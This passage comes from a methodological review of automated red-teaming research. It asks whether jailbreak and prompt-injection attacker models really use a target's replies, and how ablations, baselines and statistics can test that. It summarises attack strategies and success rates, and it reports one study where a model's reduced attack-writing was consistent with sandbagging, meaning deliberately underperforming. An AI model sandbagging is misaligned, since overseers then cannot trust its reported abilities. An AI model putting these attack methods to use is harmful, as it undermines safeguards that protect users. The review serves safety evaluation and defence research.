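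The equal-budget experiment used an internal model as the attacker instead of GPT‑Red. This model lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI gave it instructions but no training for the experiment. The target was a GPT‑5-series model with an instruction in a high-priority message, such as a developer's rule. The attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target violate that instruction. In one version it made *N* independent attempts, and in the other it made *N* attempts in sequence and could see the results of earlier ones. The attacker succeeded more often in both versions as the number of queries grew, but for the same number of queries it did better with sequential attempts, especially at larger budgets.

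This experiment is evidence that feedback helps an untrained attacker, but it doesn't measure how much GPT‑Red gains from adapting. In a separate comparison, GPT‑Red succeeded more often than GPT‑5.5 with the same number of queries. Both attackers could use the tool there, so the difference comes from training rather than feedback.

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that changes its own parameters during an attack. It has 120 attempts at each goal, divided into rounds. After each round, the method scores the attempts and adjusts a small set of additional parameters to make messages like the best ones more likely and messages like the others less likely. It gives most weight to the highest scores because the attacker needs only one success rather than a good average. The additional parameters are reset for each new goal, so this is adaptation within a scenario, even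 though it works by the same means as training.

The comparison attacker started from the same model and had the same 120 attempts, but its parameters stayed fixed. The researchers tested three versions of the attacker on four targets, and updating the parameters raised the success rate in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points. They also ran PAIR and *Tree of Attacks*, the two 2023 methods described earlier, which don't update the attacker's parameters. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three versions.

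| Target | One attempt | PAIR | *Tree of Attacks* | Best-of-N | Updated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 63.5 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 | 70.2 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 47.2 | 63.7 |

In this experiment, an attacker that read its feedback did far worse than one that ignored it, while an attacker that trained on its feedback did better than both. The poor results of the two older methods are somewhat suspect because, with 120 attempts, they sometimes did worse than a single attempt by another version of the attacker. This suggests that they were poorly suited to this attacker, a small open model with seven billion parameters.

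The gain from updating the parameters may also be somewhat inflated. The same classifier supplied part of the score that guided the updates and helped to decide the final result. The updated attacker could therefore learn to produce messages that this classifier scored highly, while the comparison attacker could not. Hu and colleagues tried to limit this by lowering the scores of messages that strayed from the original goal.

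Zhang and colleagues provide weaker evidence for adaptation. When they held the budget at ten exchanges and required three judges to agree, the same two attacks were the top two on all four targets. Both write each new message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. But the attacks also differ in their strategies and in how they handle refusals, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of feedback.

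### Why the results differ

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. I suspect the most important difference is what the attacker could learn from a failure.

Adapting matters a great deal in one of OpenAI's examples. The target had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT‑Red learned to narrow down the possibilities with a series of queries instead of guessing the whole number. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so ten independent guesses have a 0.1% chance of success. If GPT‑Red can get the target to reveal each time which half of the remaining numbers contains the PIN, 14 answers are enough to find it.

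Most requests for prohibited content do not break down so neatly. A refusal may reveal only that the last message failed, which the attacker could often have predicted. If 95% of attempts fail, a yes-or-no verdict carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The appendix by Kramár and colleagues describes two such verdicts per attempt. OpenAI's tool can return the target's actions and other signals. Hu and colleagues used a graded score that rewards partial compliance, because attempts at a hard goal almost always fail, and a yes-or-no verdict then gives the attacker nothing to learn from.

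Feedback can also make an attacker less effective. Independent attempts vary because each starts afresh, whereas an attacker that rereads its failures may keep rewording the same bad idea. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of random variety valuable when they compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy with runs that each used a different strategy from a prepared collection. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the collection only gradually caught up. A more capable attacker may be better at recognising when to abandon an approach, which could help explain why the OpenAI attacker gained from feedback and the small model used by Hu and colleagues apparently did not.

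The tools may also account for part of the difference. An attacker that can edit a file and write programs can act on feedback better than one that can only compose another message. OpenAI says its comparison attacker used the same amount of computation on independent queries, but does not say whether it could also write programs. If it could not, some of the advantage comes from the tools, not the feedback.

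Finally, the Google DeepMind test stopped at ten turns, while OpenAI saw the clearest advantage at larger budgets. An attacker might need several failures before it has enough information for adapting to help. But the appendix shows no sign of this, since repetition did better at every budget tested.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the attacker, tools, targets and budgets the same while increasing the feedback in steps, from none to a verdict, then a score, then the target's full reply. Repeating it with a weak and a strong attacker would show whether the ability to use feedback depends on general capability. None of these studies ran this experiment.

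### How to make the comparison reliable

The tester should run both versions of the attacker on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. In the earlier example, an attacker obtained the code word from 52 of 100 library chatbots with feedback and from 38 without it. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% margin of error on the 14-point gain is about 14 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. If both versions succeeded against the same 32 chatbots, only the version with feedback succeeded against another 20, and only the version without it succeeded against another 6, comparing scenario by scenario reduces the margin to about 10 points. The margin shrinks because scenarios that are easy or hopeless for both versions no longer add noise to the comparison.

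A single run per scenario is rarely enough, because an attacker with a 50% chance of success will appear either perfect or useless. With *n* scenarios and *r* runs of each version in each scenario, the variance of the estimated gain is approximately

σ²(scenarios) ÷ *n* + σ²(runs) ÷ (*n* × *r*)

The first term reflects how much the true gain varies between scenarios, and the second reflects chance variation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and the two variances are 0.04 and 0.20. Going from one run per scenario to five reduces the standard error from 4.9 percentage points to 2.8, but going to 20 reduces it only to 2.2. After that, the tester should add scenarios instead. The tester also shouldn't count 20 runs on each of 100 scenarios as 2,000 independent results, since runs on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

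Researchers often publish little about this variation. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their complete experiment, so they do not claim statistical significance. They recommend that others report how much the results vary between complete runs. In one test of GPT‑Red against GPT‑5.5, OpenAI ran each attacker three times on ten tasks and plotted the average, highest and lowest results. Three runs are better than one but give only a rough idea of the range. The attackers could also use what they learned on one task in the next, so a lucky start could affect the results on every later task.

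Both versions should get the same number of queries, but this does not make them equally expensive. Over ten turns, an attacker that rereads its whole history processes 45 earlier attempts (none on the first turn, one on the second, and so on up to nine on the tenth), while independent attempts have no history to reread. Hu and colleagues matched the number of queries sent to the target, but their method also had to compute its updates. If the question is what an adversary could achieve on a given budget, the repetition baseline should also get the extra attempts that the difference in cost would buy.

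A result at one budget can also be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of strategies, a tester who stopped after a few runs would have preferred the fixed strategy, while one who continued longer would have seen little difference. A ranking on Vicuna reversed when Nguyen and colleagues changed the budget. Originally, an attack that repeatedly rephrases its request could use up to 25 replies and the science-fiction template only one, and the rephrasing attack won by 64% to 32%. When both could use at most five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rephrasing attack's separate searches from five to one, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason for the reversal.

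The tester should therefore plot the success rates with and without feedback against the number of queries, from one up to the full budget. The tester can compute the curve for repetition using pass@k, without running more attempts. The horizontal distance between the curves is often more informative than the vertical distance. If ten attempts with feedback succeed as often as 25 without it, an attacker with feedback needs 15 fewer queries, and a developer can judge whether having to send those extra 15 would hinder an adversary.

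## Does the attacker use what the target's replies tell it?

An attacker can show a positive gain from adaptation without using the target's replies. It may have benefited from avoiding repetition, from knowing that its earlier messages failed, or from having more text to work from. To separate these causes, a tester can run a feedback ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of what the attacker sees and leaving the rest unchanged.

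### Hiding and swapping the replies

After each failed attempt in the library scenario, the tester could show the attacker its own earlier messages but hide the chatbot's replies. The tester could also add the judge's score without the reply, or replace the reply with a real one from another episode, such as an attack on a museum's chatbot.

Replacing the reply is a form of yoked control, a design from experiments on learning. One rat receives food when it presses a lever, and a second rat, in another box, receives the same food at the same times whatever it does. If only the first rat learns to press the lever, the cause must be the connection between pressing and food. Similarly, an attacker that receives swapped replies gets the usual amount of text in the usual style, but the text is unrelated to the message it just sent.

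The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for four attackers that each get ten queries per scenario. Real replies raise all four rates by 14 percentage points, but for different reasons.

| What the attacker sees | Reads replies | Avoids repeats | Follows scores | Needs any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Own messages | 40 | 51 | 40 | 39 |
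| Own messages and scores | 43 | 52 | 51 | 41 |
| Own messages and swapped replies | 39 | 51 | 40 | 50 |
| Own messages and real replies | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The attacker that reads replies does only slightly better than the baseline without the target's real replies. The attacker that avoids repeats needs only a list of what it has already tried. The attacker that follows scores uses feedback only to estimate how close it came, and it can also do this from a real reply. The attacker that needs any reply does almost as well with text from the museum. It may be learning how chatbots usually refuse, or having a reply may prompt it to write something more elaborate. Either way, it gets little from what this particular target said.

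An attacker could also do worse with swapped replies than with no replies. That would be evidence that it uses the replies, because the wrong ones mislead it. A more careful attacker might detect that a swapped reply doesn't fit its message and ignore it. The tester can make the mismatch harder to detect by taking the substitute from another run of the same scenario, at the same turn and with a similar score.

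An attacker can sometimes infer whether its message worked even when the target's reply is hidden. If a scenario ends as soon as the attacker succeeds, getting another turn means the last message failed. To remove this information, the tester has to run every scenario to the end of the query budget and judge the replies afterwards.

Editing a reply is more precise than swapping it. *ATOBench* (2026), a test for agents that look for security holes in computer systems, lets the target carry out the agent's request, then changes the response before the agent sees it. In the library scenario, a tester could change "only staff may have it" to "only members may have it" and run the attacker 50 times with each version. If the attacker claims to be a librarian after the first version and a member after the second, its next message depends on the content of the reply. This directly tests the first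 condition in the definition of adaptation, even if no attack succeeds.

### The substitution test in practice

At least one group has run the substitution test on a red-teaming model. As described earlier, the trained attacker in *CoER* lost 9.18 percentage points when it received no feedback or history. An appendix compares this with three smaller changes, including one that gave the attacker the history of other tasks. Each version was allowed at most three injections per case, across 1,187 cases.

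| What the attacker saw | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback and history | 460 | 38.75% |
| No record of its own earlier attacks | 425 | 35.80% |
| No update on the target's behaviour | 437 | 36.82% |
| History from other tasks | 427 | 35.97% |
| No feedback or history | 351 | 29.57% |

With history from the wrong tasks, the attacker succeeded in 76 more cases than with no history, about 70% of the 109 cases it gained from full feedback. *CoER* concludes that the attacker benefits from feedback about the task at hand, and the larger gain from full feedback supports this. But because most of the gain remained with the wrong history, the attacker most resembles the invented one that needs a reply but not a particular one.

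The attacker may do badly without a history partly because it was trained with one, so the situation is unfamiliar. The version without feedback also lost the record of the target's actions. That record would include what the target was doing before the first injection, which is useful background but not feedback on an attack.

The 2.78-point loss from swapping the history could also be due to chance. If the two versions were independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.9 points. Comparing them case by case would probably narrow that margin, but the appendix gives only totals. The experiment also covers only one run of one attacker against one small open model, and with three injections, the attacker has only two opportunities to use feedback.

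One example from the appendix looks more like real use of a reply. In a shopping task, the target responded to the first injection by deciding to search more broadly, and the next injection presented the search results as incomplete. But the researchers picked this example after the fact, so it doesn't show how often the attacker does this.

Research outside red teaming also suggests that models often improve over several attempts for reasons that have little to do with feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave open models up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, programming, linguistics and visual reasoning. In one condition, a model saw its earlier attempts without comments. In another, a teacher model commented on each failure. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 points over the ten attempts without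 comments and by 36.9 points with comments from the best teacher. On the other three sets of problems, the gain without comments was between 43% and 51% of the gain with them. These shares are probably too low, because the researchers chose the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

They also found that skill on the first attempt differs from the ability to use comments. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the smaller Gemma 4 31B on three of the four sets, but Gemma usually improved more and finished ahead. A strong opening attack is therefore weak evidence that an attacker will use the target's reply well.

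A record of past failures can make a model perform worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the model's most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error. The models could sometimes understand the error, but seeing the failed call made them more likely to repeat it. An attacker with this weakness responds to its history but would do better without that history.

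### Diagnosing a failure and writing the next attack

To use a reply well, an attacker has to work out why its last attempt failed and then write a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, studied these two steps separately. Their targets were agents working in simulations of a telecom company, office workflows, a customer database and a coding environment. Some attacks told the agent directly to do something harmful, and others were prompt injections. A program checked whether the harmful action had happened in the simulation.

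After each failure, a critic explained what had stopped the attack, such as a safety rule, a tool error or a missing file. An attacker then used the explanation to write the next attempt, and the simulation restarted from the same state. Within each comparison, the target, the critic and the attacker were the same underlying model, but the session (the continuous exchange in the model's context) differed.

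In the first arrangement, a separate session read a record of the failed attempt and explained why it failed, and another session wrote the next attack. In the second, the target's own session explained the failure with the whole episode still in its context, but a separate session wrote the attack. In the third, the target's session did both. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Type of attack | Separate critic and attacker | Target as critic, separate attacker | Target in both roles |
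|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 73.1 | 76.0 | 53.7 |
| Prompt injection | 49.4 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| All attacks | 57.3 | 63.2 | 46.2 |

Using the target's own diagnosis raised the attacker's overall success rate from 57.3% to 63.2%. The rate rose in all six combinations of agent software and attack type, by 1 to 16 points. The same model wrote the attacks in both arrangements, in a separate session each time, so its success depended on the content of the feedback. The improvement was larger for prompt injections, where different failures can look the same from outside. For example, an agent that never opened the poisoned document and one that opened it but ignored the instruction may both just finish the user's task.

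To find out what made the target's diagnosis useful, the researchers removed the target's written reasoning from its session and kept the rest of the history. For Claude Opus 4.7, this cut success from 42% to 25% on direct attacks and from 31% to 17% on prompt injections. For GPT-5.1, it cut success from 71% to 65% on direct attacks and from 82% to 67% on prompt injections. An ordinary adversary usually can't read the target's reasoning or ask for an explanation within its session, so the 63.2% is a better estimate of what a developer could achieve in testing than of what an outsider could.

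The reasoning test does not show whether a target without its reasoning would still be a better critic than a separate session. The same GPT-5.1 arrangement scored 71% on direct attacks in this test but 85.5% in the main comparison, so the two apparently used different tasks. The study also does not measure the gain from adaptation, because every arrangement included a diagnosis and none relied on independent attempts.

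The paper also omits the number of tasks, the attack budget and the number of runs, which its appendix lists among the things a final version should add. It gives no margins of error either, so the differences are hard to judge. Some results go against the average. For example, one test used prompt injections to try to get GPT-5.1, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, to break refund rules in the telecom simulation. In that test, the target's diagnosis reduced the success rate from 61.9% to 28.6%. The first four rows of results for direct attacks in the workflow simulation are identical to those for telecom, which looks like a copying error.

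Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selection of tasks. The target's diagnosis combined with a separate attacker again did best in all four tests, beating the separate critic by 5.0 to 11.3 points. Only the winner was the same as in the main experiment, although they describe the whole ordering as the same. The target in both roles had come last in the main experiment, but here it did better than the separate critic and attacker in three of the four tests. GPT-5.5 may be less reluctant to write attacks against itself, or better at it, or the selected tasks may have suited it.

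### Unwilling or unable

When the target's session had to write the next attack as well as diagnose the failure, overall success fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. The same model wrote better attacks from a separate session, so the drop was not due to a lack of ability. Refusals explain part of it. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and the share of individual steps with one rose from 10.1% to 33.0%.

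The change was largest for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw. It refused in almost no tasks when it wrote the attacks in a separate session, but in 84.0% of tasks when it wrote them in the target's session. Its success rate on direct attacks fell from 86.2% to 56.7%. A tester who saw only the 56.7% might conclude that GPT-5.1 is bad at turning a diagnosis into an attack.

When GPT-5.1 ran in OpenAI's own agent software, success on direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Refusals don't fully explain the drop, because the model refused in only 3.6% of tasks. Kang and colleagues call the result consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) but don't claim to have shown a motive. The drop could also have more ordinary causes, since the target's session was full of material from the task it had just done, and the separate attacker kept a history of earlier attempts that a freshly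 started target may have lacked.

Attacker refusals are a problem for any test of this kind because a refused round uses up part of the budget but sends the target nothing, which makes the target look more resistant than it is. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tried GPT-4 as an attacker, but it refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The paper therefore used a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10,000 examples of attacks. This model still refused three times in the main experiment, all in the 41 rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those refusals probably made little difference, but a refusal rate of 85% would make the results almost meaningless.

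Refusals by the attacker can also distort the measured gain from adaptation. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success each time it sends a message. Over ten independent attempts, it succeeds 65% of the time. Now suppose it refuses half the time when it can see its earlier attacks, because the harmful purpose has become more obvious. Even if the replies neither help nor hurt the messages it does send, its success rate falls to 40%. The tester would measure a gain of −25 points and might blame poor use of feedback.

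The tester should therefore report how often the attacker refuses in each condition and, if possible, repeat the test with a model that lacks refusal training. Leaving out the scenarios with refusals is not a good substitute, because attackers may refuse the most harmful goals most often, and the remaining scenarios would then no longer be comparable.

### Attacks that work on only one target

Another way to test whether an attacker uses replies is to check whether it finds different attacks for different targets. In an early training run, OpenAI trained GPT‑Red, the attacker described earlier, against nine models that did not change during the run. OpenAI then replayed the attacks found against each model on the other eight, and the successful attacks did not always transfer. OpenAI takes this as evidence that GPT‑Red had learned to inspect its target's behaviour and tailor the attack.

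This interpretation is reasonable because an attacker that ignored its target's replies would tend to send all nine models the same kinds of message, and an attack that beat one would often beat the others. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

But attacks can fail to transfer for other reasons, including chance. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working on any target, and the tester collects it because it happened to succeed against model A. It will fail 70% of the time against model B even though nobody tailored it to A. It would fail just as often if the tester tried it on A again, so the replay should include the original target.

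Some targets are also harder to attack than others. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed GPT‑Red's training attacks on several GPT models, and they worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT‑5 models. If attacks developed against model A fail on model B, but attacks developed against B work on A, B may just be more resistant. The evidence for tailoring would be stronger if each model's attacks worked on that model but failed on the other.

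An attacker that never reads a reply can still end up with different attacks for different targets. It could send each target a wide variety of messages and keep whatever works, which might be role play for one and an appeal to authority for another. An attacker trained for many rounds against the same nine models might also recognise one from the first few words of its reply and send the kind of attack that training rewarded against it. Recognising a model uses some feedback, but far less than diagnosing a new target's weakness would.

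An attacker may also tailor its messages to the scenario before it receives any feedback. In *SIR*, an attacker that had no lessons from its failures, but combined general persuasion principles to suit each case, did 6 to 18 points better than a fixed template.

A stronger test would apply the yoked control to whole targets. A tester could let GPT‑Red try its drafts on model A but send the final attack to model B, then compare the results with those of attacks it both developed and submitted against B. If GPT‑Red uses the replies to fit its attack to the target, the swap should reduce its success rate.

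### Attackers that change without adapting

An attacker's messages can also change because the target has changed. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how harmful a classifier rated the target's reply. Attackers trained this way often find a few easy attacks and keep producing variations on them. To prevent this, the researchers periodically trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original state and trained it again, so that it had to find new attacks.

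This made the attacks much more varied. The older method uses the same training procedure without changes to the target. When each method's attacker attacked the model that the other method had made safer, the new method's attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the older one's 0.07%. The new method needed only 6% more computation.

This attacker adapts during training, not within a scenario. When it writes a message, it has no earlier reply to read, so hiding or swapping replies would not change what it writes. The reset also erases whatever the attacker learned in the previous round. Its later attacks differ because the target now refuses the earlier ones.

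In attacker drift, an attacker responds to the target's replies but gradually abandons its goal. Owiredu-Ashley saw this in preliminary conversations of 30 rounds. After about 15 rounds, the attacker began to copy the target's friendly tone, and between rounds 20 and 30 it was thanking the target for its insights and no longer pursuing the goal. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that this happened because the attacker had trained on single messages, where everything it read was adversarial. In a long conversation, more and more of the text is polite and helpful, and the attacker starts to write in the same style.

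A drifting attacker can meet the first condition for adaptation, since the target's replies influence what it writes next, but it fails the second because that influence makes it less successful. Measuring adaptation by how much the messages change between turns would give this attacker a high score. To detect drift, the tester can have a judge rate whether each message still pursues the original goal, then plot the ratings by turn. The tester can also swap in friendly replies from an unrelated conversation. If these cause the same drift, the attacker is responding to the replies' tone and not their content.

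In the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley limited conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy or compliment the target. The attacker saw the target's replies but never the judges' scores. It succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three of them on the first message, before it had any feedback. In the fourth, the target refused at first, then complied after the attacker recast its request as a training exercise. Owiredu-Ashley calls this the only genuine adaptation in the data. Even this is uncertain, because each conversation ran only once and a fresh second attempt might also have succeeded. In a later version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues plan five runs for each combination of goal and target, along with a single-turn baseline.

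Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, noticed a similar drift towards harmless requests in their attacker before they trained it. They also studied a simpler use of feedback, deciding after each reply whether to stop or continue. An attacker that understands the reply should stop once the target has complied. Before training, their attacker either made nearly the same choice every time or tended to stop after refusals and continue after compliance.

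Ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix this. Within one or two updates, the attacker settled on always stopping or always continuing, whatever the target had said. The solution was to work out the correct decision after each reply and train the attacker on it directly. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, the resulting attacker succeeded 76.0% of the time in an average of three turns.

The best competitor that wrote all its messages in advance succeeded 54.8% of the time, while the best earlier attacker that read the target's replies succeeded 43.8% of the time. These attackers differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reading replies, but the result shows that access to replies does not guarantee an advantage over a fixed plan.

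### Which earlier turns does the target need?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a conversation an attack needs in order to work. They took successful attacks, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original attack score, within a tolerance ε:

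*H* = min{*k* : score from the last *k* messages ≥ original score − ε}

In 111 successful attacks with five messages each, an average of 51% of the messages were enough. Among attacks with two messages, the final message worked on its own in 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for another. Some attacks may have worked with fewer messages by luck, because the procedure can try several lengths and counts the shortest that works.

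The replay experiment measures how much the target's compliance depends on earlier turns. It doesn't show that the attacker ignored the target's replies, because it reuses messages the attacker had already written, and the attacker never reads the new replies.

An attack's effective horizon can differ completely from how much the attacker used the target's replies. In the library scenario, the guessing game about birds might still get the code word when sent alone in a new conversation, which would give an effective horizon of one, even though the attacker chose birds only because of an earlier reply. A fixed script of ten questions cannot use replies, but its effective horizon would be ten if the last question worked only after the target had answered the first nine. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to discover the later messages.

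The attacker does take part in another of their experiments, which gave five more turns to attacks that had failed after five. They restarted each attack from its highest-scoring point, with either the full history up to that point or only the final messages needed to recover the score. The extra turns raised one attack method's success rate by 10.5 points with the full history and 17.4 points with the shorter one, averaged over six targets. With another method, the increases were 14.2 and 19.2 points.

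Early turns may therefore hinder an attack, but it isn't clear whether they weaken the attacker's prompts or make the target more likely to refuse, because the shorter history removes them for both models. Finding the shorter history also takes extra queries to the target. A tester could hide the early turns from the attacker but keep them in the target's conversation. If the success rate still rose, the early turns must have been weakening the attacker's prompts.

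## Does the attacker go beyond the example strategies it is given?

Automated attackers sometimes go beyond the example strategies they are given, but less often than it seems from their transcripts. Developers usually supply these examples, which are descriptions or samples of known kinds of attack. An attacker that tries them one after another can look adaptive because it changes its approach after every refusal, even if the refusals don't affect what it tries next.

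### How examples reach the attacker

Some developers write the examples into the attacker's instructions. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR, their 2023 attacker, based on appeals to logic, appeals to authority and role play. Each set contained sample attacks, examples of how to improve a failed prompt, and explanations of why the attacks might work. Chao and colleagues found that the three sets could produce very different jailbreaks. If a tester divides PAIR's parallel conversations among the three sets, the transcripts will contain three kinds of attack even if the attacker never changes its approach within a conversation.

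AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, instead builds a library of tactics from its successful attacks and reuses them later. The library can grow beyond its starting point, but slowly. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoDAN-Turbo found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. WildTeaming, also from 2024, relies on tactics invented by the public. It draws on more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet, and combines them at random in the attacker's instructions.

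A language model can also write the examples. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to list specific instances of a goal and suggest ways to disguise the request. A smaller model, the attacker, then turned these suggestions into attacks. On goals held out of training, the attacker succeeded about 21% of the time before it was trained. The version that did best in validation reached 29%, and another version reached 38%. But the large model supplied disguises for the new goals too, and the attacks tended to use them. The experiment is good evidence that the attacker can apply supplied strategies to new goals, but it doesn't test whether the attacker can find its own strategies.

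### Working down the list

Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, used ordinary language models as attackers, without training them to attack. For conversations, the instructions suggested three tactics: posing as someone with good intentions, being extremely polite, and claiming a creative purpose. The researchers read the conversations and noticed that the attackers used these tactics, often trying several in sequence. Switching tactics might be adaptation, but an attacker that ignored every reply could also do it.

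An attacker can show a positive gain from adaptation just by trying the example strategies in order. Suppose it has five strategies, and each library chatbot reveals its code word to exactly one of them, but not always the same one. Independent attempts choose a strategy at random each time, so the chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An attacker that tries each strategy once always succeeds within five. Its gain is 33 percentage points, although it used nothing from the replies except the fact that it had not yet succeeded.

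A tester can distinguish real adaptation from reliance on the example strategies by changing the list. One control is to remove the examples and measure how far the success rate falls. Another is to shuffle them before every run. If the attacker always opens with whichever strategy comes first, its choice depends on the list's order. An attacker that responds to the target should make much the same choices whatever the order.

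In the most useful control, a program picks strategies at random from the same list, without repeats, and the same attacker writes the messages. In the example above, this control also succeeds every time within five attempts, so the apparent gain disappears. If an attacker still does better than the control, the advantage must come from picking a better strategy or writing a better message after seeing the target's reply.

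These controls show how well an attacker uses the strategies on its list, but not whether it can find others. Testing that requires holding out a strategy, for instance by deleting role play from the examples and using chatbots that yield only to role play. The attacker may still have learned role play in training, which is the kind of prior knowledge that Chollet's measure of intelligence is designed to discount. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing an arbitrary weakness. For example, the library chatbot might reveal its code word to anyone who mentions an overdue book, and hint at this by mentioning fines when it refuses. If the attacker finds the weakness more often with the hints than without them, it must have learned something from the replies that was in neither its examples nor its training.

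Kour and colleagues also tested an attacker without giving it a list of tactics. They asked it to rephrase a request and to learn from its previous attempts and the target's replies. Its most harmful result in five attempts scored 1.84 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.07 for a single direct request. They conclude that the models refine their attacks with experience, but they compare the best of five attempts with a single one and report no baseline for repetition alone.

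Their most effective tactic relied partly on plain search. At each turn, the attacker generated five messages independently and kept the one that drew the most harmful reply. This raised the average from 1.74 to 2.07 but used 25 target queries instead of five. Of the four models tested, Mixtral 8x7B was both the strongest attacker and the easiest target, perhaps because it had less safety training. A test that uses only a cautious model as the attacker could therefore underestimate what other models can do with the same instructions.

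### Learned choice against random choice

Zymet and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of learned and random choice, because both of their systems draw on the same WildTeaming collection. Their system adds a selector, a small neural network with about 2,200 adjustable numbers. For each attempt, a program draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic, and the selector gives each pair *k* a score drawn at random from a normal distribution:

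*r*(*k*) ~ N(μ(*k*), σ²(*k*))

Here μ(*k*) is the pair's predicted success and σ(*k*) reflects the uncertainty of that prediction. The pair with the highest score goes to the attacker, which writes a message. A judge model marks the target's reply as a success or a failure, and the selector updates its predictions. Because the scores are partly random, a pair with a very uncertain prediction is sometimes chosen, so the system keeps exploring. A successful pair can't be used again, so the selector has to learn about similar pairs.

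The researchers tested a selector that favours exploration and one that favours whatever has worked so far. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Target | Random choice | Selector that explores more | Selector that exploits more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 24.7 | 55.8 |

Learning clearly helped, but the selector chose the request as well as the tactic, so it could raise its success rate by asking for things the target was more willing to provide. The numbers of distinct requests and tactics suggest that this accounts for much of the improvement. The exploiting selector's 5,673 successes against Mistral 7B included only 2,613 different requests but 4,068 different tactics, whereas the same number of random draws would include about 5,400 requests and 4,600 tactics. The selector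 had therefore narrowed its requests much more than its tactics. Zymet and colleagues also suggest that the targets' defences depend more on the kind of request than on the tactic. A test with a fixed goal prevents the attacker from improving by choosing easier requests.

Another test used fixed goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The trained selector could choose only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts at each goal. It met every goal against Mistral 7B and 93.4% of goals against Llama 3 70B. The paper compares these results with published results for other attackers, not with random choice from the same tactics. Random choice had succeeded in 8.8% of attempts against Llama 3 70B in the main experiment, so 150 random attempts per goal might also have met many of the goals. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the selector contributed.

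The selector also learned things that were not specific to its target. After training on Llama 3 70B, the exploiting version succeeded in 55.5% of attempts against Mistral 7B without further learning, almost as often as the version trained on Mistral itself. The version trained on Mistral succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama, well above random choice but far below the 45.0% for a selector trained on Llama. These comparisons somewhat favor the transferred selectors, because the figures for selectors trained on the model they attacked include early attempts, when they had learned little. Still, much of what looks like tailoring to one target may be general knowledge of what language models will comply with.

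*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also compared informed and random choice of attacks. The system began with four human-written attacks, and an agent read recent papers and programmed eight more. For each request, a language model chose attacks from this library and could combine them, guided by a memory of what had worked on similar requests. Against GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69% of HarmBench requests, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% with random choice.

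The 12% for random choice is suspiciously low, because three of the four original attacks succeeded on 37%, 39% and 53% of requests when used alone against the same model, and random choice should have found one of them fairly often. Perhaps randomly combined attacks interfered with one another. Random choice looks like an unusually weak baseline here, so the 57-point difference probably overstates the value of choosing well. The memory also carries over from one request to the next, so its 26-point contribution includes learning from earlier scenarios.

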